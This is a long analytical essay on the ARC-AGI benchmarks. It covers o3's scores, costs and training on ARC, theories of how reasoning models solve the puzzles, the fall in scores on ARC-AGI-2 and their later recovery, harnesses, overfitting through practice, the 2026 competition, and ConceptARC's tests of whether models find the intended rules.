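The first row uses the semi-private set totals from *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025), $2,012 and $346,000. The second total appears to be the first multiplied by 172, ARC Prize's figure for how much more computing the larger run used. Willison did the same multiplication for the public set in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* and got more than $1.1 million. The March figures in the table are the token counts multiplied by the o1-pro price. News reports gave rounder numbers, such as "closer to $30,000" per task in Gülen's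 *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* (2025).

ARC Prize's public leaderboard had a limit of $10,000 per run, so whether o3 qualified depends on the price used. The six-sample run is well under the limit at the first and third prices, but would have cost about $20,000 at the o1-pro price. The larger run exceeds the limit at any of these prices, and Sherwood News, in *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*, noted in spring 2025 that it was missing from the leaderboard's chart. ARC Prize's own table still mixes two prices. It lists $66,772 for the six-sample run on the public set, which matches the o1-pro price. The newer price would give about $8,900.

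Token counts are a steadier measure. The smaller semi-private run used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle and the larger one about 57 million.

### Three hundred training puzzles

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested model on 75% of the public training set (300 of the 400 tasks) and gave no further details. OpenAI employees said publicly that these puzzles were a tiny fraction of the model's training data, and that the company had not tuned the final version any further for ARC.

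ARC's rules allow this training, and the leading teams of 2024 had trained their systems on far more ARC-like material than o3 had seen. But it gave o3 an advantage of unknown size over GPT-4o and o1-preview, which took the test without any announced preparation for it. The rise from 18% to 75.7% came from a combination of a better model, training on ARC, and a vote over six samples instead of a single attempt.

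*ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the objection most bluntly, though its author later withdrew the charge of cheating. It argues that people almost never write out how they solve visual puzzles, so ordinary training text contains little that would help, and a model has to learn this kind of task from very few examples. Training on ARC beforehand removes the difficulty that made the test interesting. Practice on known puzzles can considerably raise scores on unfamiliar ones, as it did for SOAR, even though each ARC task follows a different rule and 300 solved puzzles don't contain the answers to the hidden ones.

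Running the same model without the ARC training would settle this. Mitchell asked for that comparison in a footnote, and ARC Prize acknowledged in its first announcement that it had not yet done the comparison. The announcement still included that acknowledgement after ARC Prize revised its prices in December 2025, so the question seems never to have been resolved.

The closest thing to a control is the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the one tested in December and that it had not trained it directly on ARC, though some indirect exposure is likely because the tasks are public. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports semi-private scores of 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium, o3 returned no answer for seven of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked those wrong. At the high setting,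 o3 answered only 37 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept that result off the leaderboard because the tasks o3 answered first were mostly the easier ones. The released model scored below 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

The 23-point gap between 53% and 75.7% should not be attributed to training on ARC alone, because the released model also used less computing power for each answer, accepted images as well as text, and had been tuned for chat and other products. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that it was smaller.

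The released o3 was not trained directly on the puzzles but scored about three times as much as o1-preview, so direct training cannot explain most of that improvement. Practice on the training puzzles raised the scores of SOAR's five models by between 10 and 19 points. Subtracting a gain of that size from the December o3's six-sample score leaves between 57% and 66%, still higher than every earlier entry on the semi-private set. This is a rough guess, because SOAR's models practised much more intensively on ARC and were probably much weaker to begin with.

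ARC Prize's April article also describes the preview as trained on "75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". Taken literally, that would mean 750 tasks, including some of the evaluation puzzles. The April wording is probably imprecise, since the December statement is more specific and Mitchell also gives the number as 300 of the 400 training tasks.

### Chollet's account of how o3 works

Chollet, who had argued for years that language models could not adapt to new tasks, called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that the model could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. However, he did not consider it AGI and pointed out that it still failed some very easy puzzles.

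Chollet's explanation starts by treating an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human writing. A prompt retrieves one of these programs and the model applies it, which works as long as the store contains a suitable one. A new task may need a combination of programs that nobody has written down, and Chollet thought that earlier models had no way to assemble one when given the task.

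In his view, o3 assembles it in its chain of thought, the text it writes before answering. The chain serves as a program in ordinary language. For the blob-counting puzzle, o3 might try counting rows in one chain, then reject that because it contradicts the third demonstration. In another, it might combine two notions familiar from elsewhere, grouping cells that touch and counting the groups, which fits all three demonstrations. If that is roughly what happened, o3's correct answers involve transfer between domains as well as within-task generalisation, since the notions came largely from text and code.

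Chollet also pointed out a weakness of searching through programs written in English rather than Python. Only the model itself can run an English program, and it can misapply a correct rule or accept a wrong one.

Much of this was speculation, because OpenAI had not disclosed how o3 works. ARC Prize knew the scores, the number of samples and the number of tokens. Chollet inferred that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought and that a second model judges which are promising. He suggested that the search may resemble the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which explores a branching tree of moves. He also believed that the method depended on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled. He warned "we can only speculate" when he introduced the mechanism, but his conclusion states as fact that o3 works by searching through programs in natural language.

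Mitchell quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who thought the tree-search idea was misguided and suggested that o3 might be "just the forward passes from one language model". In his view, the model writes one long text, which can include an idea, a problem with it and a new attempt, and no separate program manages the search.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which OpenAI published two months later, fits Lambert's view somewhat better. It compares an early version of o3 with a version of o1 that relied on a human-designed procedure for generating and selecting solutions to programming problems. The early o3 had no such procedure, only more reinforcement learning, which is training by reward for successful results. It reached a rating of 2,724 on the contest site Codeforces, compared with 2,214 for the o1 version. It had also learned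 to check its work. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs. This suggests that a model can learn to generate and test ideas within its own chain of thought, without a search procedure designed by people. However, the paper doesn't cover ARC, and it doesn't rule out a further component in the system that ARC Prize tested.

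The token counts don't settle the matter either. The larger run reached 57 million tokens per task because OpenAI chose to repeat each puzzle 1,024 times, at about 56,000 tokens per attempt. Chollet thought a single task could take tens of millions of tokens because the search had to explore an enormous number of paths. A single attempt of 56,000 tokens could still include many false starts, since even the largest answer grid takes only about 1,800.

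### Is it trial and error?

Pfister and Jud, of the Swiss laboratory Lab42, accepted that o3 searches and concluded that its score is therefore weak evidence of intelligence. They argue that every rule in ARC can be built from a small, fixed stock of operations, such as those in Hodel's language, so a solver only has to find the right combination and never has to decide how to represent the problem. It can also test a combination on the demonstrations before submitting it. A solver can therefore succeed by trying huge numbers of candidates, and Pfister and Jud believe that o3 did this using a great deal of computing.

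Pfister and Jud argue that most problems outside ARC lack both features. Someone who presses the wrong buttons on an unfamiliar coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver can't try a thousand ways of taking a bend. A robot can rehearse in simulation, but only if people already understand the situation well enough to simulate it. Pfister and Jud therefore conclude that a method that needs unlimited trials without consequences would be no basis for AGI. They propose measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system achieves many different goals in many unfamiliar worlds with little prior knowledge. They have only outlined this benchmark, with examples that include a robot that has to build a shelter on a simulated Mars and a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe.

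Their description of ARC is largely right, though a rule that fits every demonstration can still be the wrong one. Their description of o3 is weaker, because it relies on Chollet's guess about the mechanism, including his explanation of the token counts. That description also fits the six-sample run badly. Hodel's language allows about 655 million chains of four operations. In that run o3 wrote about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, so even at just ten tokens per candidate, it could have tried no more than 33,500. To solve three quarters of the puzzles, it must have proposed sensible rules early. Mitchell at first called the result "brute-force compute", but then decided that heuristic search was a better name because the model generates its attempts intelligently.

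Chollet answered the charge that o3 relied on brute force by saying that no amount of computing would have got these results from GPT-4. That is hard to reconcile with his foundation's estimate, from the same month, that Greenblatt's method could reach 85% with GPT-4o by trying 100 million programs per puzzle. A more defensible claim is that o3 needed far fewer attempts than that method would.

Pfister and Jud could answer that o3 proposed good candidates because of what it had learned in training, and they do attribute its score to knowledge as well as computing. The disagreement then returns to how much knowledge a system had before the test. Nobody outside OpenAI knows this for o3, so the score cannot show how intelligent o3 is by Chollet's 2019 definition. It does show that o3 could combine what it knew to find rules that fit unpublished puzzles, which, as far as anyone knows, OpenAI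 had not trained it on.

Pfister and Jud's strongest point concerns problems outside ARC, and it holds regardless of how o3 solves ARC tasks. Berman had already made part of this point when he noted that ARC solutions are easy to check.

Mitchell's main doubt was whether o3's rules reflected general concepts. She gave the example of a neural network that played the video game Breakout very well but did far worse when researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels, apparently because it had learned responses to particular pixel patterns and had no concept of a paddle. A system that solves an ARC puzzle about shapes may likewise lack the general idea that the puzzle suggests to a person. She wanted to see o3 tested on variations of single puzzles, on other puzzles about the same concept, and on the same concepts outside ARC. The hidden set includes none of these by design, because its tasks are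 meant to differ from one another. *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025) later addressed part of the question by examining the rules o3 gave for its answers to ConceptARC puzzles.

### Reading a grid as a string of digits

A model might fail at ARC because it can't read the puzzles properly. This is another possible explanation for GPT-4o's earlier score of 5%, which Chollet took as a sign that such models cannot adapt to anything new. A language model usually receives a grid as rows of digits, one after another. In the second demonstration of the blob puzzle, two of the 3s are directly above and below each other in the last column, but in the text they are four cells apart. In a grid 30 cells wide they would be 30 cells apart, or about 60 tokens with the separators.

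Mikel Bober-Irizar, who had worked on ARC languages with Banerjee, looked for signs of this in the results. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (2024), he sorted the 400 public evaluation tasks by the total number of cells in their demonstration grids. The blob puzzle has 54, far fewer than most. Language models before o3 did well on the smallest tasks but struggled with anything above 512 cells, while o3 could handle up to perhaps 4,096. People's success did not depend on grid size in an earlier study, which gave every task to about ten online workers. The average worker did worse than o3 on small tasks but better on the largest ones.

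Larger puzzles might need more reasoning, so Bober-Irizar also tested enlarged versions of the same puzzles. He doubled every row and column, which leaves the picture looking the same but quadruples the number of cells. He started from 57 tasks that OpenAI's o1-mini had solved in ARC Prize's tests and ran the model on them again. It solved 39 on the first try. It solved 8 of the enlarged versions of those 39.

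Some of that loss would have happened anyway, because o1-mini doesn't solve the same puzzles every time. Of 57 tasks it had solved once, it solved 39, or 68%, a second time. At that rate, another run at the original size would have solved about 27 of the 39, and probably more, since o1-mini had already solved these twice. That is far more than the eight it solved at the larger size. Enlarging a puzzle can also change its rule slightly. In the blob puzzle, the answer would become a strip two cells high with two columns for every blob, which adds a step. But such changes seem unlikely to account for most of the difference.

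The model had just inferred these rules from the demonstrations at their normal size, so it probably failed on the enlarged versions because it misread the larger grids or made a slip in writing out the larger answer. Bober-Irizar saw both problems in o3 too. In several of its failures, o3 clearly had the right idea but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size. A low ARC score can therefore understate how well a model infers the rules for new tasks.

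GPT-4o scored 5% when it had to produce the grids directly and 43% when it wrote programs in Greenblatt's system, which supports the same conclusion. Part of that difference must come from the system's many attempts per puzzle, but the low score can't mean that GPT-4o was unable to find the rules.

Bober-Irizar also concluded that some of o3's sudden jump may reflect steady progress in handling long inputs. Most of the public evaluation tasks cluster around 1,024 cells, so a model gains few tasks when the largest size it can handle grows from 256 cells to 512, but gains a large part of the benchmark at once when that size passes 1,024.

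It is uncertain how widely this result applies, because the experiment covers only puzzles that o1-mini could already solve. It doesn't show whether perception or reasoning caused the model to fail the others, and many of those may have required reasoning it couldn't do at any grid size. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the workers saw coloured pictures rather than strings of digits. Bober-Irizar left open whether the fault lies with the benchmark or the models, since one might reasonably expect a general intelligence to cope with a larger grid.

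Giving models pictures instead of text does not remove the problem. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) suggest that text loses the two-dimensional layout, while images keep it but can blur the boundaries between cells, because a model divides an image into patches that may not line up with the grid. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, propose that the gap between people and models that take images comes mainly from the models' perception and less from their reasoning. One way to locate a model's errors would be to ask it for its rule in words and have a program or a person apply that rule. A wrong rule would point to a failure in reasoning or in reading the demonstrations, while a right rule with a wrong grid from the model would point to a failure in execution.

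## Why did scores fall on ARC-AGI-2, and why did they recover?

By the end of 2024, scores on ARC-AGI-1 had little room left to improve. At its higher compute setting, o3 had scored 87.5% on the semi-private set, and ARC Prize estimated that a large ensemble of 2024 competition entries could reach 81% on the private set. In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a set of harder puzzles in the same format. The version of o3 that OpenAI released a month later scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set and 3% on ARC-AGI-2's. By the summer of 2026, the best commercial models scored above 90% on both benchmarks.

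The fall and the recovery need separate explanations, because scores fell when the same systems were tested on different puzzles and recovered when other systems were tested on those puzzles.

### Why ARC Prize replaced the first version

Chollet and colleagues began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, three years before o3. They worried mainly that the original tasks could be solved by brute force. Entries in the 2020 competition had together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by program search, so nearly half of the set might measure computing power more than reasoning.

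The 81% ensemble also showed that the benchmark could no longer clearly measure how much better a new system was. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, only about 16 points above this combination of low-compute methods, and a single score in that range has a standard error of about 4 points.

The organisers had also reused the same 100 private tasks in four competitions, and the public evaluation tasks were easier than the hidden ones. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* adds that most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one or two reasoning steps and that their transformations show statistical regularities. These regularities favour a model trained on many similar puzzles, even if its training data included none of the hidden tasks.

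### What changed and what stayed the same

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format of the first version. Its puzzles still assume only core knowledge, and each has its own rule. But the grids are generally larger and contain more objects, and each puzzle involves more ideas. A typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has one main transformation, such as objects falling to the bottom of the grid. In the new version, Chollet and colleagues wanted solvers to combine rules, and they describe four ways in which a puzzle can require this:

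- Several rules apply at once. In one puzzle, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, rescales the coloured objects and puts each one into a hole of the same shape.
- A rule applies repeatedly. The solver places objects one after another, and the position of each depends on where the previous one ended up.
- A rule depends on context. The solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline determines which side.
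- The puzzle defines its own symbols. Coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes serve as a key, and every shape takes the colour of the rectangle that has as many holes as it does.

The blob-counting puzzle could be made harder in the same way. The output might still be a strip with one cell per blob, but a key in the corner of the grid might set its colour, and it might run downwards whenever the largest blob has a hole. Each step is easy on its own. Suppose a solver can think of ten plausible rules each for the strip's length, colour and direction. It has 30 rules to consider if it can check each feature separately, but 1,000 combinations if it can only compare complete outputs with the demonstrations. Interacting rules therefore greatly increase the computation needed for blind search, while someone who notices that the strip has the right length can settle that part first.

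ARC Prize addressed the uneven difficulty by testing the tasks on people and sorting them into evaluation sets whose average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point. However, it put most newly written tasks in the hidden sets and left tasks that were already public in the public set. The public set can therefore be easier for a model that has seen some of its tasks, even though the sets are about equally hard for people.

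The organisers also changed how they score the competition. During the 2025 contest, participants saw only their scores on the semi-private set of 120 tasks. After the contest closed, the organisers calculated the final scores on a separate private set of 120 tasks. Teams could still tune their systems to the semi-private tasks, but this no longer directly fitted the systems to the tasks that decided the prizes.

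### The same systems on both versions

Chollet and colleagues give semi-private scores for seven systems as of May 2025:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The ARChitects, 2024 | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3, medium | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o4-mini, medium | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| o3-mini, high | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| o1-pro, low | 23.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.7, with 8,000 tokens of reasoning | 21.2% | 0.9% |
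| icecuber, 2020 | 17.0% | 1.6% |

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 are too low to rank the systems. With 120 tasks, o3's 3.0% means fewer than four solved, and icecuber's 1.6% means about two. Their 95% intervals overlap, running from about 1% to 8% for o3 and from under 1% to 6% for icecuber. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise from crude heuristics or accidental matches. But systems rarely get a whole grid right by accident, so some of these solutions may well be genuine.

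The fall was far too large to be noise. It was similar across very different systems, which each kept only 4% to 9% of their ARC-AGI-1 scores. Icecuber learns nothing from data, so what language models absorbed from the web cannot explain its fall.

### Failed transfer or harder puzzles?

ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine more rules than those in ARC-AGI-1, have larger grids and resemble familiar patterns less closely. ARC Prize also designed them to resist program search. Any of these changes could have lowered scores, and because they were made together, the fall in scores alone can't show how much each contributed.

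There is good evidence that scores fell in large part because the puzzles were harder. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that success rates on ARC-AGI-1 were already below 10% for puzzles that required multi-step reasoning and abstraction. A test made up entirely of such puzzles would produce very low scores even if no system had become worse at them. People also take five to ten times as long on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, depending on which of ARC Prize's averages one uses.

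Grid size probably also contributed. A model that has trouble reading or copying large grids, as o1-mini did in Bober-Irizar's experiment, would lose points on ARC-AGI-2 even if it identified the rules correctly.

Some further loss would come from puzzles that require several rules at once. If a model gets a single rule right 53% of the time, it gets three independent rules of the same difficulty all right about 15% of the time. That would account for much of o3's fall, but o3 scored only 3%, and it would take five or six such rules to bring the score that low. The calculation is crude, since rules differ in difficulty and often interact, but it suggests that the new puzzles differ from the old ones in more than the number of rules.

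Failed transfer would mean that a solver had the concepts it needed but couldn't combine them in an unfamiliar puzzle. Chollet and colleagues suspect this is happening. In the stacking puzzle, they think current systems might recognise that the shapes should be stacked but fail to see that the outline determines the side. One could test this by giving the same model both the original puzzles and simpler ones that each use a single rule from an original, on grids of the same size. A model that solved the simpler puzzles but not the original would have failed to combine the rules. The ARC-AGI-2 paper doesn't include such a test.

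It therefore seems certain that the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are harder, and plausible that models did worse partly because they failed to combine rules. The fall also limits what we can conclude from the ARC-AGI-1 scores. Chollet had written that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, and its results on hidden puzzles supported him. But whatever the released o3 had learned to do with unfamiliar grid puzzles worked only on fairly simple ones.

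### How the scores came back

Scores began to recover with the commercial models of late 2025. Chollet and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.81 per task. That score is about ten times o3's. NVARC won that year's offline competition with 24.03%.

The leading commercial models continued to improve in 2026. An updated version of Gemini 3 Deep Think had a reported score of 84.6% in February, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a reported score of 92.5% in July. Alberto's commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6* also puts the new model above 90% on both static versions, and he remarks that their charts now look the same. These figures are presumably for the semi-private set, which ARC Prize normally uses to test commercial models.

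| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Task set | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | o3, medium | 3.0% | Semi-private | ARC Prize's test |
| November 2025 | NVARC | 24.03% | Private | Competition result |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | Semi-private | ARC Prize's test |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | 84.6% | Presumably semi-private | Reported score |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | Presumably semi-private | Reported score |
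| September 2026 | Eight of Cognizant's transformers | About 22% | Public evaluation | Developer's own figure |

The gap between scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 has not closed for every kind of system, so a high score on the first still doesn't guarantee a high score on the second. Cognizant's small transformers, for example, solve far fewer of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2 than in ARC-AGI-1.

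The models of 2026 may be better than o3 at reasoning and at reading large grids. They also had more opportunity to learn from ARC-AGI-2 itself, because its public tasks had been available since March 2025. The scores alone don't show which of these differences explain the recovery.

Some models also use far more computation. Chollet and colleagues cite an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000, more than 1,400 times as many. They note that the higher reasoning modes use more tokens even when a puzzle does not require them. Since 96 tokens leave little room for trying out and rejecting rules, perhaps the puzzle was easy for Gemini 3 Pro, or the model had seen it, or one very like it, before.

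### What a harness adds

A model's score can also rise without any change to the model. In late 2025, ARC Prize tested a harness that the AI company Poetiq had built around Gemini 3 Pro, and found that it raised the score from 31% to 54%. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the harness runs code for a puzzle, checks whether it is correct and repairs any errors. It then combines several independent runs to make the answer more reliable.

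Chollet and colleagues call this kind of process a refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves a candidate solution in response to feedback. They also apply the term to test-time training, which improves a network's weights, and to two evolutionary systems from 2025. Berman's system revises instructions in English, and Eric Pang's revises Python programs. Pang's system also builds a library of useful code as it works, much as DreamCoder extended its own language. If code from the solution to one puzzle helps solve another, the system itself carries out transfer between tasks.

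Both scores in the Poetiq comparison come from Gemini 3 Pro, one with the harness and one without, so the model's training and exposure to ARC were the same. The 23-point gain is almost four standard errors and must come from the harness's additional attempts, checks and repairs. Without the harness, the model still missed 69% of the tasks, despite whatever it had learned about ARC beforehand.

The improvement raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 per task, about 38 times as much. Poetiq itself reported a similar gain with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task. The method also has the limitation that Berman noticed in 2024, which is that it relies on the demonstrations to provide an automatic check. Chollet and colleagues say that the harnesses they have seen are specific to one domain, though they think more general ones are possible wherever such a check exists.

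They also expected companies to build harness improvements into their own models. If that happened in 2026, a customer who sends a puzzle to a commercial model may also be using a harness without knowing it. Comparing Gemini 3 Pro in 2025 with GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 would then mix the effects of better training and a better search procedure.

Even search without a neural network has made some progress on ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, which uses evolutionary search, guided by hand-written detectors for core-knowledge patterns, to find short programs that account for a puzzle's grids. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks, using 30 seconds of CPU time per task. Icecuber's 1.6% was on different tasks, but the difference suggests that guided search works better than blind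 search on ARC-AGI-2.

Case and Danger could look at the public tasks while designing those hints, so their score might be lower on hidden tasks. They also combined AlexNot with NVARC's system and scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. NVARC scored 24.03%, but on a different set of tasks, and the gap is only about 1.3 standard errors, so the higher score is weak evidence that AlexNot's solutions improve results on hidden tasks.

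### Practising on millions of puzzles

ARC Prize attributes part of the recovery to heavy practice on similar puzzles, which it calls knowledge-dependent overfitting. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation describes how a company could provide such practice for a model that can already reason to some extent:

1. It asks a model to invent puzzles in the style of ARC.
2. The model tries to solve them.
3. A program checks the solutions, which is possible because ARC answers are easy to verify.
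4. The company trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and then repeats the process.

After training on millions of puzzles, a model would have to adapt very little, because most hidden tasks would closely resemble something it had seen. This could happen even if every task had a unique rule. Suppose, for illustration, that the designers draw on 200 basic notions. There are then 19,900 ways to combine two of them and about 1.3 million ways to combine three. A million randomly generated puzzles that each combine three notions would cover slightly more than half of the triples, so a model could have practised the combination a hidden task requires without having seen an identical puzzle.

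The smaller experiments with SOAR and with Li and colleagues' synthetic puzzles show that this kind of practice works. Companies also have a reason to try it, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC scores in 2025 in the documents that accompany their models, as Chollet and colleagues note. None of this shows that any of these companies generated ARC puzzles on a large scale. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the overfitting was accidental or intentional.

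"Overfitting" is a slightly odd name for the problem, because an overfitted model normally does badly on new data, while these models do well on hidden tasks too. But a high ARC score may not show that a model can handle puzzles unlike those it has practised on. If it doesn't, the score shows what Chollet's 2019 paper calls local generalisation, when he wanted ARC to measure broad generalisation.

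The design of ARC-AGI-2 may have made the problem worse. To correct the uneven difficulty of the first version, Chollet and colleagues wanted results on one evaluation set to predict results on the others. But the more similar the sets are, the more practice on public puzzles will help with the hidden ones. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation recommends that private tasks differ in kind from any public examples. Both aims can be met in principle, because two sets can be equally hard for people and still involve different ideas.

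The foundation's argument also conflicts with its claim, in the same paper, that no prior knowledge or previously learned heuristics help in solving ARC-AGI-1. If that were true, practice on similar puzzles could not have inflated the scores. SOAR's results suggest that the claim is wrong and that the worry about practice is reasonable.

Some evidence counts against the strongest form of the argument, that practice removes the need to adapt at all. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models that answer without test-time reasoning still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. If the leading companies had trained their models on nearly every kind of puzzle, the models might be expected to recognise the rules immediately. However, a model that practised on chains of reasoning may be able to use what it learned only when it reasons at length, so this evidence doesn't rule out a large effect from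 practice.

### What Gemini's colours prove

The direct evidence for exposure is the trace in which Gemini 3 Deep Think, unprompted, called two digits by their ARC colours. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because picking two different colours at random from a list of ten would give both correct answers only 1 time in 90. The model had probably already learned to connect grids of digits with ARC's colours.

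But Gemini could have learned ARC's colour code from very little material. Public software for displaying the puzzles uses the code, and many discussions of the benchmark describe grids by colour. A model trained on such material might recognise the format without having trained on millions of generated puzzles. The trace also doesn't suggest that Gemini had seen any hidden task. It proves that Gemini had been exposed to ARC material, but not how much it had seen or whether that improved its score.

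As with o3, measuring the effect of ARC training would require comparing the same model with and without it, and no company has published such a comparison for a leading model. Deciding what to remove from the training data would also be difficult, because deleting the official puzzles would leave imitations, solution programs and articles that explain the rules.

An easier experiment would replace the ten digits with unfamiliar symbols, to make the format harder for a model to recognise. A large drop in its score would show that it depended on familiar surface features or had trouble reading the new symbols. A small drop would not show that it generalises broadly, since it could recognise a familiar rule in any notation. New puzzles based on different ideas would test broad generalisation better, but they might also be harder, and the result would then be as difficult to interpret as the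 fall in scores from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2.

For these reasons, nobody can say how many of GPT-5.6 Sol's 92.5 points depend on earlier practice with ARC. Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points with a better procedure, which shows only that exposure to ARC was not enough for the model to reach the higher score.

### The competition of 2026

The offline competition avoids one of the uncertainties about commercial models, because no company has received its private tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets a target of 85% on the private set for the 2026 contest. Because 2026 was to be the contest's last year, the foundation also promised the grand prize to the top scorer.

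Four teams passed 85%, and the best score was 91.25%. These figures appear in a press release for the winning team, Gerer's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), which is not a neutral source, but a news report, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the same ones. Both date the foundation's announcement to 4 December 2026. The winner was Yi-Chia Chen, who worked with Simon Frieder and competed under the name of his Austrian research project, Fields Model. Gerer states that the system used open-source AI.

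A rise from 24.03% to 91.25% in one year would make it much harder to attribute high scores on ARC-AGI-2 to leaked tasks. It would also fit a January 2026 prediction by Chollet and colleagues, who wrote that reaching the accuracy target was now mainly an engineering problem, but that matching human efficiency still required new scientific ideas.

The result doesn't settle whether the score depended on practice, because an offline system can train on any number of similar puzzles before the contest begins, as NVARC's did in 2025. Faisal attributes 2026's progress in general to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but neither he nor Gerer explains how Chen's system works or what data she trained it on. Faisal also mentions a much smaller model, with 76 million parameters and no earlier training, that reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. If that figure is right, a system can now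 solve about a third of these puzzles without general knowledge from the internet, though it probably still needs practice on ARC.

The winning teams had to publish their solutions, and Gerer links to Chen and Frieder's paper and code. Other researchers could therefore train the same system with fewer ARC-like puzzles, or with none that share ideas with the public tasks, and see how far its score falls. They cannot run this experiment on the commercial models.

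## Does a correct answer mean the solver found the intended rule?

An ARC score depends only on how many output grids are correct. A solver can therefore earn a point using a rule the puzzle's designer didn't intend, as long as that rule gives the correct grid for the test input.

In this small invented puzzle, each input is a strip of three cells and each output is a single cell:

```
Demonstration 1   Demonstration 2   Test A       Test B

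3 5 8             7 4 1             2 6 9        6 2 9

Output: 5         Output: 4         Output: ?    Output: ?
```

One rule is to output the middle cell. Another is to sort the three digits and output the second smallest. Both fit the two demonstrations and give 6 for test A, but for test B the first gives 2 and the second gives 6. The digits only stand for colours, so their numerical order means nothing. Someone looking at coloured squares is unlikely to think of sorting them, but a language model that receives digits might.

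A designer who thinks in colours could easily create this coincidence without noticing. If the three colours are different and in random order, the middle cell holds the middle digit one time in three, so two demonstrations both fit the sorting rule one time in nine. When they do, the sorting rule gives the right answer on a single test input one time in three, and on all of three test inputs only one time in 27.

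Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave almost exactly this sorting rule for a real puzzle about the middle colour of a strip, and its answer was correct. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, classify such a rule as correct but unintended, because it fits the demonstrations without using the idea that the puzzle is about. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*)

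### Many puzzles about one idea

The strip puzzle comes from ConceptARC, a benchmark that Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell built in 2023. They point out in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* that a system may solve one counting puzzle some other way, without being able to count. They therefore chose 16 concepts, such as counting, inside and outside, and top and bottom, and wrote ten puzzles for each. Every puzzle has three test inputs, so there are 30 per concept and 480 in all.

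The puzzles in a group differ widely. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape. In another, it keeps lines with the same orientation. In a third, it compares two halves of a grid and copies both if they match, but only the left half if they don't. A shortcut that works for one of these is unlikely to work for the other two.

Moskvichev and colleagues tested 415 people online, the two best programs from the 2020 competition, and OpenAI's GPT-4. All had three attempts at each test input.

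| Solver | Average over the 16 concepts | Weakest concept | Strongest concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 83% (order) | 97% (cleaning up) |
| icecuber, first in 2020 | 51% | 23% (copying) | 77% (extending to a boundary) |
| Second-place program | 28% | 3% (top and bottom in a stack) | 57% (top and bottom in a flat grid) |
| GPT-4 | 19% | 3% (extracting objects) | 33% (centre) |

Icecuber did much better on ConceptARC than on ARC's private tasks, where it scored about 21%, because ConceptARC's puzzles are easier by design. But it solved only 18 of the 30 counting inputs. If the benchmark had included only one counting puzzle, Icecuber might have solved it and appeared able to count.

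People and Icecuber also made different kinds of mistakes. People often had the right idea but applied it incorrectly. For example, one participant copied an object to the right place but deleted the original. Icecuber's answer to the same puzzle showed no sign of an attempt to copy anything.

These machine scores are now out of date. The method has also proved less reliable than it seemed, partly because, as Moskvichev and colleagues acknowledged, a few of the puzzles are ambiguous and a few allow shortcuts, such as copying the test input.

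### Grading the rule as well as the grid

Beger and colleagues gave the 480 test inputs to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model to produce the output grid and state its rule in words. The models received the grids as digits in one condition and as images in another, and worked both with and without the ability to run Python. They had one attempt at each input, mostly at medium reasoning effort.

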